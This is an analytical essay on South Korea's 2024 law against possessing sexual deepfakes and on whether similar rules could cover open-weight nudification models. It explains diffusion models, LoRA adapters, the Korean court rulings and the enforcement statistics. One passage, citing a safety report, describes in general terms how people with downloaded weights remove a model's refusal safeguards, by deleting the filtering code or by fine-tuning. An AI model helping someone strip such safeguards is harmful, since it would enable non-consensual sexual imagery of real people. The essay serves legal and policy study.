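# South Korea's ban on possessing sexual deepfakes as a template for regulating open-weight nudification models

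## Background: the Korean law, nudification and open-weight models

Since 16 October 2024, South Korea has punished people who possess, buy, store or watch a sexual deepfake, even if they did not make or share it. A sexual deepfake, or "false video product" in the statute, is an image, video or audio recording of a real person that someone has edited or generated into sexual form without that person's consent. Many are made by nudification, the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual one. Some of the AI models that can do this are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, copy and keep the model files. The Korean offence covers the deepfakes but not the models. This raises the question of whether a state that may punish people for keeping the deepfakes could also punish them for keeping or sharing the models that make them.

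### The Telegram rooms and the 2024 amendment

The law came weeks after a scandal. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* dates the start of the scandal to 19 August 2024, when a series of cases began to emerge, first at some universities. Ko Narin, a Hankyoreh newspaper reporter, suspected there were more and searched the messaging app Telegram. According to The Star's *Inside the deepfake porn crisis engulfing Korean schools* (2024), Ko found dozens of chat groups whose members posted photographs of women they knew and used AI software to turn them into fake pornography within seconds. Some groups were devoted to a single high school or middle school. In one, members were told to post more than four photographs of a person along with her name, age and neighbourhood. Another, for underage pupils at one school, had over 2,000 members. By the end of the week, activists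 had named more than 500 schools and universities as targets, although nobody had formally verified the lists, as ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* noted.

The largest channel that the Hankyoreh exposed had about 227,000 participants, who could upload a photograph and get a sexual image back, according to Truthdig's *Inside South Korea's Thriving Digital Sex Abuse Machine*. Reporters for Daum's *Generative AI drives surge in deepfake porn* gave a similar bot a picture of a woman who did not exist, and 30 seconds later it returned a face on a nude body. After some free samples, the bot charged 49 cents a picture in cryptocurrency, with payments starting at $4.90. Police were investigating eight such channels at the time. The customers of these bots had no AI model on their own phones and instead sent photographs to someone else's machine,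 which returned the images.

Making a sexual deepfake was already a crime in South Korea if the maker meant to distribute it, with a maximum of five years in prison, as CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos* explains. The law did not cover people who made deepfakes for private use or only viewed what others had posted. On 26 September 2024 the National Assembly voted 241 to 0, with 8 abstentions, to criminalise both. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* reports the vote and the new penalty for possession or viewing, which is up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,600). The maximum sentence for making a sexual deepfake rose to seven years, regardless of intent.

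The cabinet approved the amendment on 10 October. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials* quotes the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, as worried that many perpetrators were teenagers who did not know they were committing a serious crime. Police had by then detained 387 people that year over alleged deepfake crimes, more than 80% of them teenagers. The amendment took effect on 16 October, the day it was promulgated. That date was later important when the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) had to decide how to treat pictures saved years earlier. The possession offence is the fourth paragraph of Article 14-2 of the sexual violence statute. The Ministry of Justice's official English listing (2024) still titles that article "Distribution of False Video Products".

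### What an image model is and how people adapt one

An image model is a program that produces pictures from a written instruction (a prompt), from another picture, or from both. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of models that developers have tailored to harmful uses, explains that most freely available image models start with random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. In the most common design, diffusion, the developer adds random noise to a captioned photograph and has the program estimate what was added. When the estimate is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers. After a very large number of these corrections, the program can start with pure noise and, guided by a prompt, remove it in stages until a picture is left.

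Those internal numbers are the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced AI models, describes them as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. An image model's weights fill a file of perhaps a few gigabytes. A model is open-weight if its developer has published that file, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model on their own computer. Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 are well-known examples.

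Nudifying someone requires a model that can work from an existing photograph. One method is inpainting, in which the user marks a region of the photograph, in this case the clothing, and the model fills in only that region to match its surroundings. Another is face swapping, which puts the victim's face on a different body. Both techniques are dual-use, meaning they have lawful as well as harmful uses. Inpainting, for example, can remove a stranger from a holiday photo.

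Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 are also base models, general-purpose models from which other people make adapted versions. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples so that it does one thing better. People can use it to improve a model's watercolours or its explicit nudes. A model's specialisation is the degree to which it has been adapted to one kind of output, in this case sexual images of real people. Adapted versions can be adapted again. Wang and colleagues mention a model called WAI-NSFW-illustrious-SDXL. SDXL is the base model, Illustrious is a derivative of it, and the first part of the name refers to a further version for sexual content. Nothing in the name points to real people, and legislators drafting a law against nudification tools would have to decide whether that matters.

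Fine-tuning can produce a complete new set of weights, called a checkpoint, or a much smaller add-on called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers. For example, a table *W* with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. Full fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two smaller tables, *B* with 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* with 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Their product, *BA*, has the same shape as *W*, and the adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. The add-on needs to store only *B* and *A*, which together hold 16,000 numbers, so it is small enough to send to a friend. But it can't produce pictures without the base model. This has legal consequences, because someone who has only a LoRA has only part of a tool.

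An identity LoRA is trained on pictures of a single person, rather than on a style or type of scene, so that the base model can depict that person in any setting the prompt describes. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a study of the technical questions that new laws on sexual imagery raise, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note that a few images and consumer hardware are enough to train a LoRA. A classmate's social media account would supply enough images.

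### Downloading a model and using a service

People can use the same model through a service or download it and run it themselves. With a service (a website, an app or a chat bot), the user uploads a photograph, and the operator's server runs the model and returns the picture. The operator can see, refuse, charge for or record each request. A user who downloads the model runs it on their own computer, where nobody else sees the requests or the pictures. Developers of open-weight models often require people to give contact details and accept rules of use before downloading, but Mai and colleagues point out that this only records who obtained the model and cannot control what they do with it.

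A hosted service can block prompts that call for nudity, so a user has to trick it. A user who has the model's weights can remove the safeguard, either by deleting the code that blocks harmful results or by fine-tuning the model until it no longer refuses, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. The report adds that many users lack the skill or the motive to do so, but this matters less once someone skilled has uploaded a modified model for everyone else.

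The two routes overlap when a bot operator downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it. How often this happens is unclear. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) map the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. They observe that nudification apps advertise their use of generative AI without naming the underlying model, and they know of no study that has traced the connection between the apps and the models. It is plausible, but not established, that the Telegram bots of 2024 ran on open-weight models.

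### Who stands between the model and the picture

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), a study of German criminal law, breaks the process into steps. Someone develops a model and publishes it, a user downloads it or uses a service instead, the user asks for an illegal picture, the model generates it, and the user may then store or share it. The study covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which Korea too handles under a separate statute, but the steps are the same for pictures of adults. Including those who adapt models and those who store them for download, at least six kinds of people may be involved in one picture. In the table, a host is a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai that stores models for others to download.

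| Person | What the person does | What the person holds | Reach of the Korean possession offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Trains a general model and publishes the weights | The model | None |
| Fine-tuner | Adapts the model and uploads a checkpoint or LoRA | The adapted model and the pictures used to train it | Only any sexual deepfakes among those pictures |
| Host | Stores models for others to download | Copies of models, often with sample pictures | Only samples that are sexual deepfakes |
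| App operator | Runs a model as a service | The model, perhaps also customers' pictures | Only stored sexual deepfakes |
| User | Asks for the picture | The picture, and the model too if downloaded | The picture |
| Viewer | Receives or watches the picture | A copy, or nothing | The picture, even if only watched |

The Korean offence depends on possessing the image. A fine-tuner who keeps sexual deepfakes as training data commits it, but would no longer be committing it after deleting them, even if they kept the finished model. Those involved may also commit other crimes. An app operator whose server generates the images for money closely resembles someone who makes and distributes them. In the German analysis, the user is generally the main offender, while the person responsible for the model may be liable for assisting if they acted with intent.

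The table omits search engines, app stores, advertising platforms, payment processors and cloud companies, which Ding and colleagues also count among the technologies that keep the trade going. Some sites list models without hosting the files. Wang and colleagues describe CivArchive, for example, as an index of links to files stored elsewhere. Vague statutes can leave even the people in the table unsure of their legal position. Ding and colleagues found that several US states punish the "creation" of such images without clearly defining who in the supply chain is the creator. It could be the user who typed the prompt or the developer who trained the model.

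### Five punishable acts and two transfers

Mai and colleagues divide the conduct that a criminal law can punish in this area into five categories: making the content, possessing it, distributing it, creating or providing a tool or service that produces it, and creating or providing materials that teach others how to make it. If a student uses a model to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude picture, that counts as making. Saving the picture is possession, and posting it in a chat room is distribution. Whoever trained the LoRA or ran the bot that the student used provided a tool, and whoever wrote the setup guide provided instructions. Korea's Article 14-2 covers making, possession and distribution, but has no paragraph on tools or instructions.

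Lawyers would call the rule against keeping or watching the picture a possession offence, which a person can commit by having or viewing something without making or sharing it. A rule against making, adapting, offering or providing the tool is a supply offence, which applies whether or not the supplier ever uses the tool. The five acts do not separately cover a person who merely keeps a tool, although a few recent laws aimed at CSAM do punish that. A Korean-style rule for models would be aimed at such a person, who has a nudification model on a hard drive but cannot be shown to have made anything with it.

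Applying the Korean offence to open-weight models would mean banning possession of tools rather than images. A sexual deepfake already depicts its victim, while a model file depicts nobody until someone runs it, and its owner may never use it to make sexual deepfakes. This difference is small for an identity LoRA trained on nude composites of one named woman, but very large for an unaltered base model. A ban on possessing tools would also apply to different people. In the case of the Telegram bots, it would have covered operators who kept a model on their own machines but hardly any of the 227,000 participants, who kept none.

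The other transfer keeps the object the same but changes the act from possessing tools to distributing them. It can seem the easier of the two because criminal law usually treats supply as worse than possession, but that reasoning fits some distributors better than others. Korea follows the usual pattern for sexual deepfakes, with a maximum sentence of seven years for distributing one and three for keeping one. The reasoning fits a fine-tuner who uploads a model and advertises it for undressing classmates. It is harder to apply to hosts, which store great numbers of files uploaded by strangers, and to base-model developers, most of whose users may be doing nothing wrong. A rule designed for one person with one file on a disk gives little guidance on what a host must know about each file, or how much harmful use by strangers a developer must answer for. The case for punishing supply also doesn't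 depend on the case for punishing possession, so a legislature could punish people who make and share nudification models without punishing those who merely keep one.

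## What the Korean offence punishes and what must be proved

To convict someone of keeping a sexual deepfake, a Korean prosecutor must prove facts about both the file and the person who kept it. The rule is in Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes, and the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) restated it in a ruling of 30 April 2026. The article covers a photograph, video or audio recording of a person's face, body or voice that someone has, against that person's will, edited, composited or processed into a form that can arouse sexual desire or shame. It also covers copies of such files.

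### Which files the article covers

Article 14-2 does not mention AI, and it applies however the recording was edited. In August 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) let stand a conviction under the article over pictures of a minor. In one, the defendant had put the victim's face on an unknown woman's body. For another, the defendant had placed a penis against the mouth in a photograph of the victim and photographed the result, which required no software. Baek and Park (2025), in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report on Gyeonggi Province's response to deepfake sex crimes, summarise a study by Han Min-kyung of 124 first-instance judgments in which courts considered Article 14-2. Most of the material in those judgments consisted of clumsy edits and photographs smeared with semen. The National Assembly never had to define nudification, because the article covers a nudified photograph whichever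 model produced it.

Article 14-2 applies only if someone has edited the material. It does not cover posts that place a victim's everyday photograph and personal details beside a sex video of somebody else, so that readers think the victim is the person in the video. Baek and Park, who describe these posts, think they can do at least as much harm as a composite.

The image must also be sufficiently sexual. Financial News describes a complaint against a district-office employee over deepfake images. The police found no sex crime, reasoning that the exposure was not excessive and that the images showed nothing that could be interpreted as a sexual act. Their decision does not bind the courts, and another police force might have read "sexual desire or shame" more broadly. But if these officers were right, possessing images from an app that puts people in underwear instead of stripping them might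 not be a crime.

The editing must be against the person's will, which under the Supreme Court's 2026 summary includes pictures that the person agreed to at the time but did not later agree to have distributed. Proving unwillingness is easy when the victim is a classmate who has gone to the police, but harder when nobody knows who is in the picture. The Supreme Court faced that problem in 2023 under Article 14, the neighbouring rule on genuine sexual recordings. The defendant had posted a photograph of an unidentified naked couple sitting on a bed to an online baseball forum. The court allowed the prosecutor's appeal and quashed the lower ruling. When nobody can ask the people in a picture, judges have to infer their wishes from circumstances such as how the picture was taken and how the defendant obtained it. The same approach should work for a deepfake of an unidentified woman, provided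 that she is a real person.

A sexual deepfake of a minor may fall under the separate CSAM statute, which carries much heavier penalties. In the 2025 case, the Supreme Court held that a composite does not count as material in which a real child appears, because the maker has created an image of the child. If it depicts a sexual act, it can still count as a representation that viewers would clearly recognise as a child. Judges must weigh the figure's looks, the victim's real age and identity, the source of the picture and the scene it shows. The pictures in that case did not qualify, so the defendant was convicted under Article 14-2 instead. Prosecutors who rely on the CSAM statute alone risk an acquittal. Herald Business reports that a court in Cheonan acquitted a man in his twenties charged with possessing CSAM after he paid 20,000 won (about $13) for composites of underage celebrities'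 faces on other women's nude photographs.

### Why the person must be real

A district court in Goyang, near Seoul, acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-generated pictures of nude women in a Telegram chat room. His lawyer argued that the women were virtual people whom AI had created, and the court found that the evidence did not establish whether there were any real victims. Jung (2026) recounts the case in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*, drawing on an earlier report in the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo.

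The prosecution had to prove that the women were real, and it failed. The charge was distribution, but the possession offence covers the same kind of item, so someone who had only saved the pictures would have had the same defence. Earlier composites rarely allowed this defence, because the face pasted onto a body usually came from a real person. An image model can produce a convincing face that belongs to nobody, and it looks much the same as the face of a real person whom the police will never find.

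A bill before the National Assembly would remove the difficulty. Huh Young and nine other lawmakers of the ruling Democratic Party proposed the bill, which would punish people who use AI or similar technology to make sexual material of a fictional person who could be mistaken for a real one. According to Jung, it covers possessing, buying, storing or watching the material as well as making or distributing it, and would carry the same penalties as for sexual deepfakes. In August 2026 a subcommittee of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee was reviewing the bill.

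If the bill passes, prosecutors will have to show that the person in a picture looks real, but will no longer have to find her. That is much easier to prove, but the reason that best explains the present offence would no longer apply. In Han's view, as Baek and Park summarise it, the law should protect a person's right not to be sexually objectified against her will. A fictional woman has no will, so the bill needs a different justification. Its sponsors cite sexual humiliation and disgust, and the difficulty of telling virtual people from real ones.

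There is also a gap for pictures of real people. Article 14-2 covers editing a recording of someone, which includes nudifying a photograph. It is less clear that it covers a picture that a model generates from a written prompt. Suppose someone uses an identity LoRA of a particular woman to generate a sexual scene from a written description. The LoRA was trained on her photographs, but the picture itself is generated without one. She would notice no difference between this picture and a nudified photograph. Baek and Park regard "composites without an original" as outside the offence, and warn that people may turn to them to evade it. A prosecutor could reply that training a model on photographs and then generating from it processes those photographs indirectly. It is unclear whether a Korean court would accept that, since judges must read criminal statutes narrowly.

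### Making a deepfake and keeping one

Until the 2024 amendment, prosecutors had to prove that the maker of a deepfake meant to distribute it, and convictions often depended on this. Han found that judges read the requirement strictly, and a defendant who had shown the picture to nobody could say it was for private use. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024) reports that the amendment put making a sexual deepfake on the same level as illegal filming by dropping the requirement and raising the maximum penalty.

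A possession offence is still useful because prosecutors who charge someone with making a picture have to prove who made it. In the Telegram rooms, one person might supply the photograph, a bot or a stranger might produce the composite, and dozens of others might save it. The possession offence applies to everyone who saved it, even if nobody identifies the maker.

The offence covers four acts (possessing, buying, storing and viewing), the same four that the Assembly had already used in 2020 for illegally filmed material. Buying and viewing are listed because Korean courts read "possession" narrowly. In its 2026 ruling, the Supreme Court defined possession as putting an item where one can control it and keeping it under that control. It cited two earlier CSAM decisions that show how much this definition leaves out.

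In one of them, which the Supreme Court of Korea (2023) decided in June 2023, a man had paid 40,000 won to the operator of a pornography site and received a link to a Google Drive folder with 1,125 illegal items. He opened the folder and checked the number and size of the files, but did not watch or download any. Two courts convicted him of possession because he could access the files at any time. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a link only gives the location of files on a server that somebody else controls, and being able to download a file is not the same as having it. The court added that its ruling no longer left a gap in the law, because the Assembly had since made buying such material an offence.

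The other decision, from October 2023, is closer to the deepfake scandal. The defendant had joined seven Telegram channels and chat rooms run by strangers, where 480 items of CSAM were posted, and stayed in them until his arrest. He had also posted 20 videos in two channels of his own. The Supreme Court held that he possessed the 20 videos, because he controlled the channels they were in, but not the 480 items, because there was no proof that he had downloaded them or forwarded them to a channel of his own. He had recognised from thumbnails what the rooms contained, but this did not change the result.

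People who joined a room full of sexual deepfakes did not possess them merely by staying in it. They may well have viewed some, which is now a crime in itself, but a prosecutor has to prove that they did. Viewing is the part of the offence that covers the most people, and it is also the hardest to prove. A saved file stays on the phone as evidence, while viewing may leave no record. The October 2023 decision concerned a possession charge and did not settle whether scrolling past thumbnails counts as viewing.

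### Pictures saved before October 2024

The amendment took effect immediately, so people with old deepfakes on their phones had no grace period to delete them. The Supreme Court ruled on their legal position in 2026 (case 2026do541).

On 5 May 2019 the defendant combined a female university classmate's face with a picture of an unknown woman baring her breasts, and saved the composite on his phone. By about 21 December 2020 he had saved 195 sexual deepfakes. He kept them until investigators seized them on 16 December 2024, two months after possession became a crime. He also had 113 real sexual videos, saved between 2014 and May 2020, whose possession became a crime on 19 May 2020. The lower courts convicted him on the other charges he faced, which included selling and distributing CSAM.

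However, the Gwangju High Court had acquitted him in December 2025 of possessing the deepfakes and the 113 videos. It reasoned that someone who first possessed a file lawfully begins a new, punishable act of possession only by acting to maintain or strengthen his control over it after the new law takes effect. Copying the files to a new phone might be an example. The prosecution had not proved any such act. On this reasoning, a person who left his collection untouched after October 2024 would have been safer from conviction than one who acted to keep control of it.

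The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement of a fresh act. Korean lawyers call possession a continuing crime. It begins when a person knowingly takes control of the item and lasts until that control ends. The defendant was therefore still possessing the pictures on and after 16 October 2024, and a court can punish him for that period. It cannot punish him for the years before, when possessing them was not yet a crime, because Article 1 of the Criminal Act (Ministry of Government Legislation, 2023) provides that the law at the time of the act determines whether it is a crime. Liability runs from 16 October to about 16 December 2024 for the 195 deepfakes and from May 2020 for the 113 videos. The court quashed the whole judgment and sent the case back to the Gwangju High Court.

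The date matters less when the law increases the penalty for an existing crime. In a case decided in March 2023, a man had copied CSAM in May 2019 and kept it until 11 August 2020. In June 2020, the penalty for possessing it rose from a maximum of one year in prison to a minimum of one year. The Supreme Court applied the harsher penalty because it was in force when his possession ended. In 2026, the court distinguished that situation from the creation of a new offence.

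Under the 2026 ruling, a possession offence can apply to material from before the law even though an offence of making or supplying cannot, which is one of its main attractions for a legislature that acts late. The defendant made the composite of his classmate before the Assembly added Article 14-2 in 2020, so making it was no offence under the article, and no later law could turn it into one. But keeping the picture became a crime in October 2024, and the only way to avoid committing it was to delete the file.

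### Whether the holder has to know

On 25 September 2024, the day before the final vote, the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee inserted the word "knowingly" into the possession offence. According to The Asia Business Daily, its members were concerned that people might be investigated or punished for storing or viewing a deepfake without realising what it was. Others thought the word would clash with existing law and legal terminology. Opposition lawmakers then proposed an amendment to delete "knowingly", and the full Assembly adopted the bill without it.

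The Asia Business Daily drew the obvious conclusion that people could now be punished for viewing or possessing a deepfake even if they did not know it was one. Other coverage missed the deletion. *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024), published that evening, still said the new law targeted people who "knowingly" possess and view deepfake pornography.

Article 14-2 probably still requires knowledge, even though it does not contain the word "knowingly". Article 13 of the Criminal Act bars punishment of a person who was unaware of the facts that make the conduct a crime, unless a statute specially provides otherwise, and this rule extends to offences in other statutes. Omitting a word is hardly a special provision. If it were, most Korean crimes would not require knowledge, since few of them mention it. This reading also makes sense of the worry about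 a clash with Article 14, which punishes the possession of illegally filmed material in almost the same terms, without the word "knowingly". Adding the word to Article 14-2 alone would have given defendants no new protection, but it would have let prosecutors argue that Article 14 does not require knowledge.

The Supreme Court's wording in 2026 supports this reading. The court said that both possession offences begin when someone starts to possess the item "knowing" what it is, although neither provision contains that word. It took the wording without comment from the March 2023 decision on CSAM, which applied a statute that did contain the word. The judges did not have to decide whether someone who did not know would be guilty, because the defendant had made at least one of the composites himself and could hardly have claimed ignorance. Still, it would be odd for the court to define the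 start of the crime by a fact that prosecutors do not have to prove.

A case about buying CSAM provides further support. The CSAM statute, as the Supreme Court quoted it in October 2023, had "knowing" before possession and viewing but not before purchase. Yet Seoul Newspaper's *A teenager indicted for violating the 'Scam Law'* (2025) reports that a court acquitted a teenager who had paid for a link to an adult Telegram room, because it could not conclude that he had recognised the material as CSAM. His ignorance would have been no defence if the missing word made buyers liable regardless of what they knew. Although this was a single trial, it tests the press's reading of the deepfake law quite directly and contradicts it.

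Knowledge can be hard to prove. Yoon, in *20s Acquitted for Downloading 657 Child Sexual Exploitation Files from 'Telegram n-bunbang'*, reports that the Ulsan District Court acquitted a man who had downloaded 657 files, because the file names were strings of letters and numbers that did not reveal their content. Prosecutors can rely on circumstantial evidence such as the name of a chat room, the captions or the price. Korean courts also accept a weaker form of intent, in which a person realises that something may well be true and goes ahead anyway, so "I never asked" is a weak defence for a man who saves pictures from a chat room devoted to humiliating acquaintances.

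The more convincing a deepfake is, the more plausible it is that a viewer did not know what it was. Someone may take a good composite for an ordinary, unedited commercial film. Since the Goyang acquittal, it also matters if a viewer makes the opposite mistake and believes that the woman in the picture is an AI invention. In either case the viewer would be unaware of a fact that makes the item illegal. The Supreme Court has not ruled on people who learn the truth about a deepfake later and keep the file, but its reasoning about old files suggests that their possession becomes criminal on the day they find out, with no further act needed.

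The committee's fear that innocent people would be investigated is harder to dismiss than its fear that they would be punished. Police usually learn what a person knew only after seizing their phone, so people who innocently received a deepfake may have to go through a search before the general rule helps them. The word "knowingly" would have done little to change this.

### One file, four people

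Suppose that in 2025 an office worker runs a colleague's profile photograph through a nudification model and saves the nude picture on his laptop. He sends it to the owner of a Telegram channel, who posts it as a free preview and also sells copies. A customer pays, receives a link and downloads the file. Somebody else views the preview without saving it.

The maker is guilty of making a sexual deepfake, whether or not he meant to send it to anyone. Sending it to the channel owner is distribution. Whether he is also guilty of possessing his own picture depends on the Supreme Court of Korea's (2021) rule for CSAM. The defendant in that case had made victims photograph and film themselves and had kept the 162 files. The court held that the crime of making such material absorbs the possession that naturally follows from it, unless the maker later begins a new and separate possession. The same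 logic probably applies to deepfakes, although the penalties for making and possessing them are closer together than they are for CSAM. The rule would not have helped the defendant in the 2026 case with his 2019 picture, because there was no crime of making to absorb the possession.

The seller is guilty of distribution. Article 14 sets a minimum of three years in prison for distributing genuine recordings online for profit, and Article 14-2 now sets the same minimum for deepfakes. Selling a link instead of the file would probably not protect the seller. In the October 2023 decision, the defendant ran a chat room and had posted a link there to a stranger's channel. The Supreme Court treated this as distributing the 113 items in that channel, because members of the chat room could reach them directly.

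The buyer commits the offence by buying, even if he never opens anything but the link. Downloading the file adds possession, which continues until he deletes it, and looking at it adds viewing. He remains liable for the purchase after deleting the file. The person who only opened the preview is liable for viewing. In 2022 that person would have committed no crime, as Jo and Jang complained at the time in *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished*.

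| Person | Offence under Article 14-2 | Penalty | What the prosecutor may struggle to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Making, then distributing | Up to 7 years or 50 million won for each | That this person made the picture |
| Seller | Distributing for profit online | At least 3 years | Who runs the channel |
| Buyer | Buying, possessing and viewing | Up to 3 years or 30 million won | That the buyer knew what the file was |
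| Viewer | Viewing | Up to 3 years or 30 million won | That the viewing took place, and that the viewer knew |

All four charges require the image to depict a real person, here the colleague in the photograph, and none involves the model on the maker's laptop. If the maker had asked the model for an imaginary woman, none of the four people would be guilty under Article 14-2 as it stands, though the pending bill would cover them all if she looked real. If the colleague were 17 and the picture showed a sexual act, the CSAM statute could apply, and the buyer and the viewer would then face at least a year in prison.

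## What the Korean law has done in practice

Two weeks after possessing a sexual deepfake became a crime, South Korean police began a year-long crackdown on online sexual offences. Between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025 they recorded 4,413 cases, solved 3,411 and apprehended 3,557 suspects, detaining 221, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). In the previous year they had solved 2,273 cases and apprehended 2,406 suspects.

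Deepfakes were the largest category, with 1,553 cases, ahead of CSAM (1,513), illegal filming (857) and other illegal sexual content (490). The four categories total 4,413 reported cases, of which deepfakes made up 35.2%. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung Min-ho, 2026) gives 35.2% as a share of the cases that police detected, but 1,553 would be 45.5% of the 3,411 they solved. A wider police count, which adds deepfakes of minors that fall under the CSAM statute, puts the total at 1,827 crimes. Police solved 1,462 of them (80%) and apprehended 1,438 people. *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025) reports that they detained 72.

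The 80% clear-up rate covers only crimes that the police hear about. If a man saves a deepfake of a colleague and shows it to nobody, she has no reason to report it. The possession offence was meant to cover people like him, and a clear-up rate can't measure how many of them there are.

About half of all the suspects were teenagers. Financial News and Jung Min-ho both put the share at 47.6%, but Jung also gives a count of 1,761, which is 49.5% of 3,557. The two figures would agree if the total were about 3,700. Police may have counted some people twice, since they entered deepfakes of minors in two categories, according to The Korea Herald. Among deepfake suspects the teenage share was higher, at about 62%, or 895 people. That was down from 81% in the period from January to late October 2024, when 411 of the 506 people apprehended over deepfakes were teenagers. The earlier period included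 the school scandal, which may explain much of the difference.

Neither these results nor those for the following year give a separate count of people suspected only of possessing or viewing a deepfake, which would be the best guide to how much the new offence adds. In June 2026 the police published interim results for the second crackdown, with a single total of 1,506 suspects for people who produced material or ran distribution networks, people who distributed it, and people who bought, possessed or viewed it (Jang Ha-young 2026, *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*). According to The Korea Herald, officials attributed the rise in arrests during the first crackdown partly to the amended law. But the same amendment widened the offence of making a deepfake, so the extra arrests could have come from that change rather than from the new offence.

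### Fewer police cases, more videos online

The best evidence that the law deters people comes from the second police crackdown, which ran from 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026. *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (Kim A-rin, 2026) reports 4,411 cases of online sexual violence in that period. Police solved 3,267 of them, caught 3,430 suspects and detained 148. Deepfake cases from January to October fell about 27%, from 1,603 in 2025 to 1,176 in 2026. The police attributed the drop to tougher punishment and the wider government response.

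Those two figures must use a broader definition than the crackdown totals, because the police counted only 1,168 deepfake cases in the whole second crackdown, which covered a longer period than either figure. The narrower count also fell, from 1,553 cases in 365 days to 1,168 in 349, a drop of about a fifth in the daily rate.

A general loss of interest among police or victims would not easily explain the fall in deepfake cases, because other kinds of cases rose. Between the two crackdowns, illegal filming went from 857 cases to 1,115 and other illegal sexual content from 490 to 814, so the total hardly changed. The cause seems specific to deepfakes. It could be the new penalties, or it could be that deepfakes no longer dominated the news as they had in late 2024, so fewer people looked for pictures of themselves.

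The Korea Communications Standards Commission, the media regulator, reviews illegal material online and asks for its removal. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that the number of deepfake sex videos the commission received for review exceeded the previous year's figure.

| Period | Videos sent for review | Change on the previous year |
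|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 | – |
| 2022 | 3,574 | +87% |
| 2023 | 7,187 | +101% |
| 2024 | 23,109 | +222% |
| 2025 | 15,808 | −32% |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 | +65% at an annual rate |

The number of videos fell by almost a third in 2025, the first full year after the amendment, but the first eight months of 2026 brought more videos than all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 26,000, 13% above the record set in 2024.

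Police cases can fall while the number of videos rises, because one case may involve many videos. Moon describes a 15-year-old boy who made and distributed 590 deepfake videos of female celebrities through three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. A handful of people like him could make more videos than hundreds of pupils who stopped would have made. Copies also multiply without any new crime by a Korean resident, for example when a foreign site reposts an old collection.

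The regulator's count also depends on how actively people search for videos. During the first crackdown, police asked the commission to delete or block 36,135 illegal videos of all kinds, so more policing can mean more videos in the series. Baek and Park's figures for the commission's removal and blocking requests are almost the same as those for review. They give 23,107 for 2024, and their numbers for the previous three years are identical to the review figures. Either the commission acted on nearly everything it received, or both sets of figures come from the same tally. In both cases, the series measures the commission's workload. A successor commission took over after September 2025, and the handover may have reduced that year's total.

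### Why neither series isolates the law

Reports of deepfake crimes had already dropped sharply before the amendment took effect on 16 October 2024. A crackdown had begun on 28 August, just after the Telegram rooms were exposed. By 25 September police had received 812 reports that year, 367 of them since the crackdown began, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). A month later the total was 964, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year*, which also gives the daily average for one week in September and one in October. The other rates in the table are calculated from the totals.

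| Period | Deepfake reports or cases per day |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 August 2024 | 1.9 |
| 7 to 13 September 2024 | 17.6 |
| 26 September to mid-October 2024 | about 6 |
| 18 to 25 October 2024 | 2.9 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 4.3 |
| 17 November 2025 to October 2026 | 3.3 |

Most of the fall in reports from the September peak came before the new offence took effect. The National Assembly passed the amendment on 26 September, so some people may have deleted their files or left the chat rooms in anticipation. But the peak is probably a poor measure of how many deepfakes people were making that week. Victims were learning from the news and from activists' lists that pictures of them might exist, and they were reporting incidents from months earlier. Reports would have fallen once that backlog cleared, whatever the law.

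Whether the rate appears to have risen or fallen therefore depends on the starting point. The present rate is far below that of September 2024, but nearly twice that of the first eight months of 2024, before the scandal and the amendment. Longer comparisons also have problems. Baek and Park give 180 police reports for 2023 and 964 for 2024, but The Korea Times gave 964 as the total up to 25 October, so the true increase over the full year was probably larger.

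The amendment also made previously lawful conduct a crime, so a successful law of this kind should raise recorded crime at first, even if people's behaviour stays the same or improves. Baek and Park note that other amendments in late 2024 extended undercover investigations, until then limited to crimes against minors, to cases with adult victims. Kim A-rin reports that police ran 879 undercover investigations in the second crackdown, an increase of about 243%, and apprehended 877 people through them. More undercover work normally produces more recorded cases, which makes the fall in 2026 somewhat more impressive, but the figures do not show whether possession penalties, undercover officers, school campaigns or fading publicity caused it.

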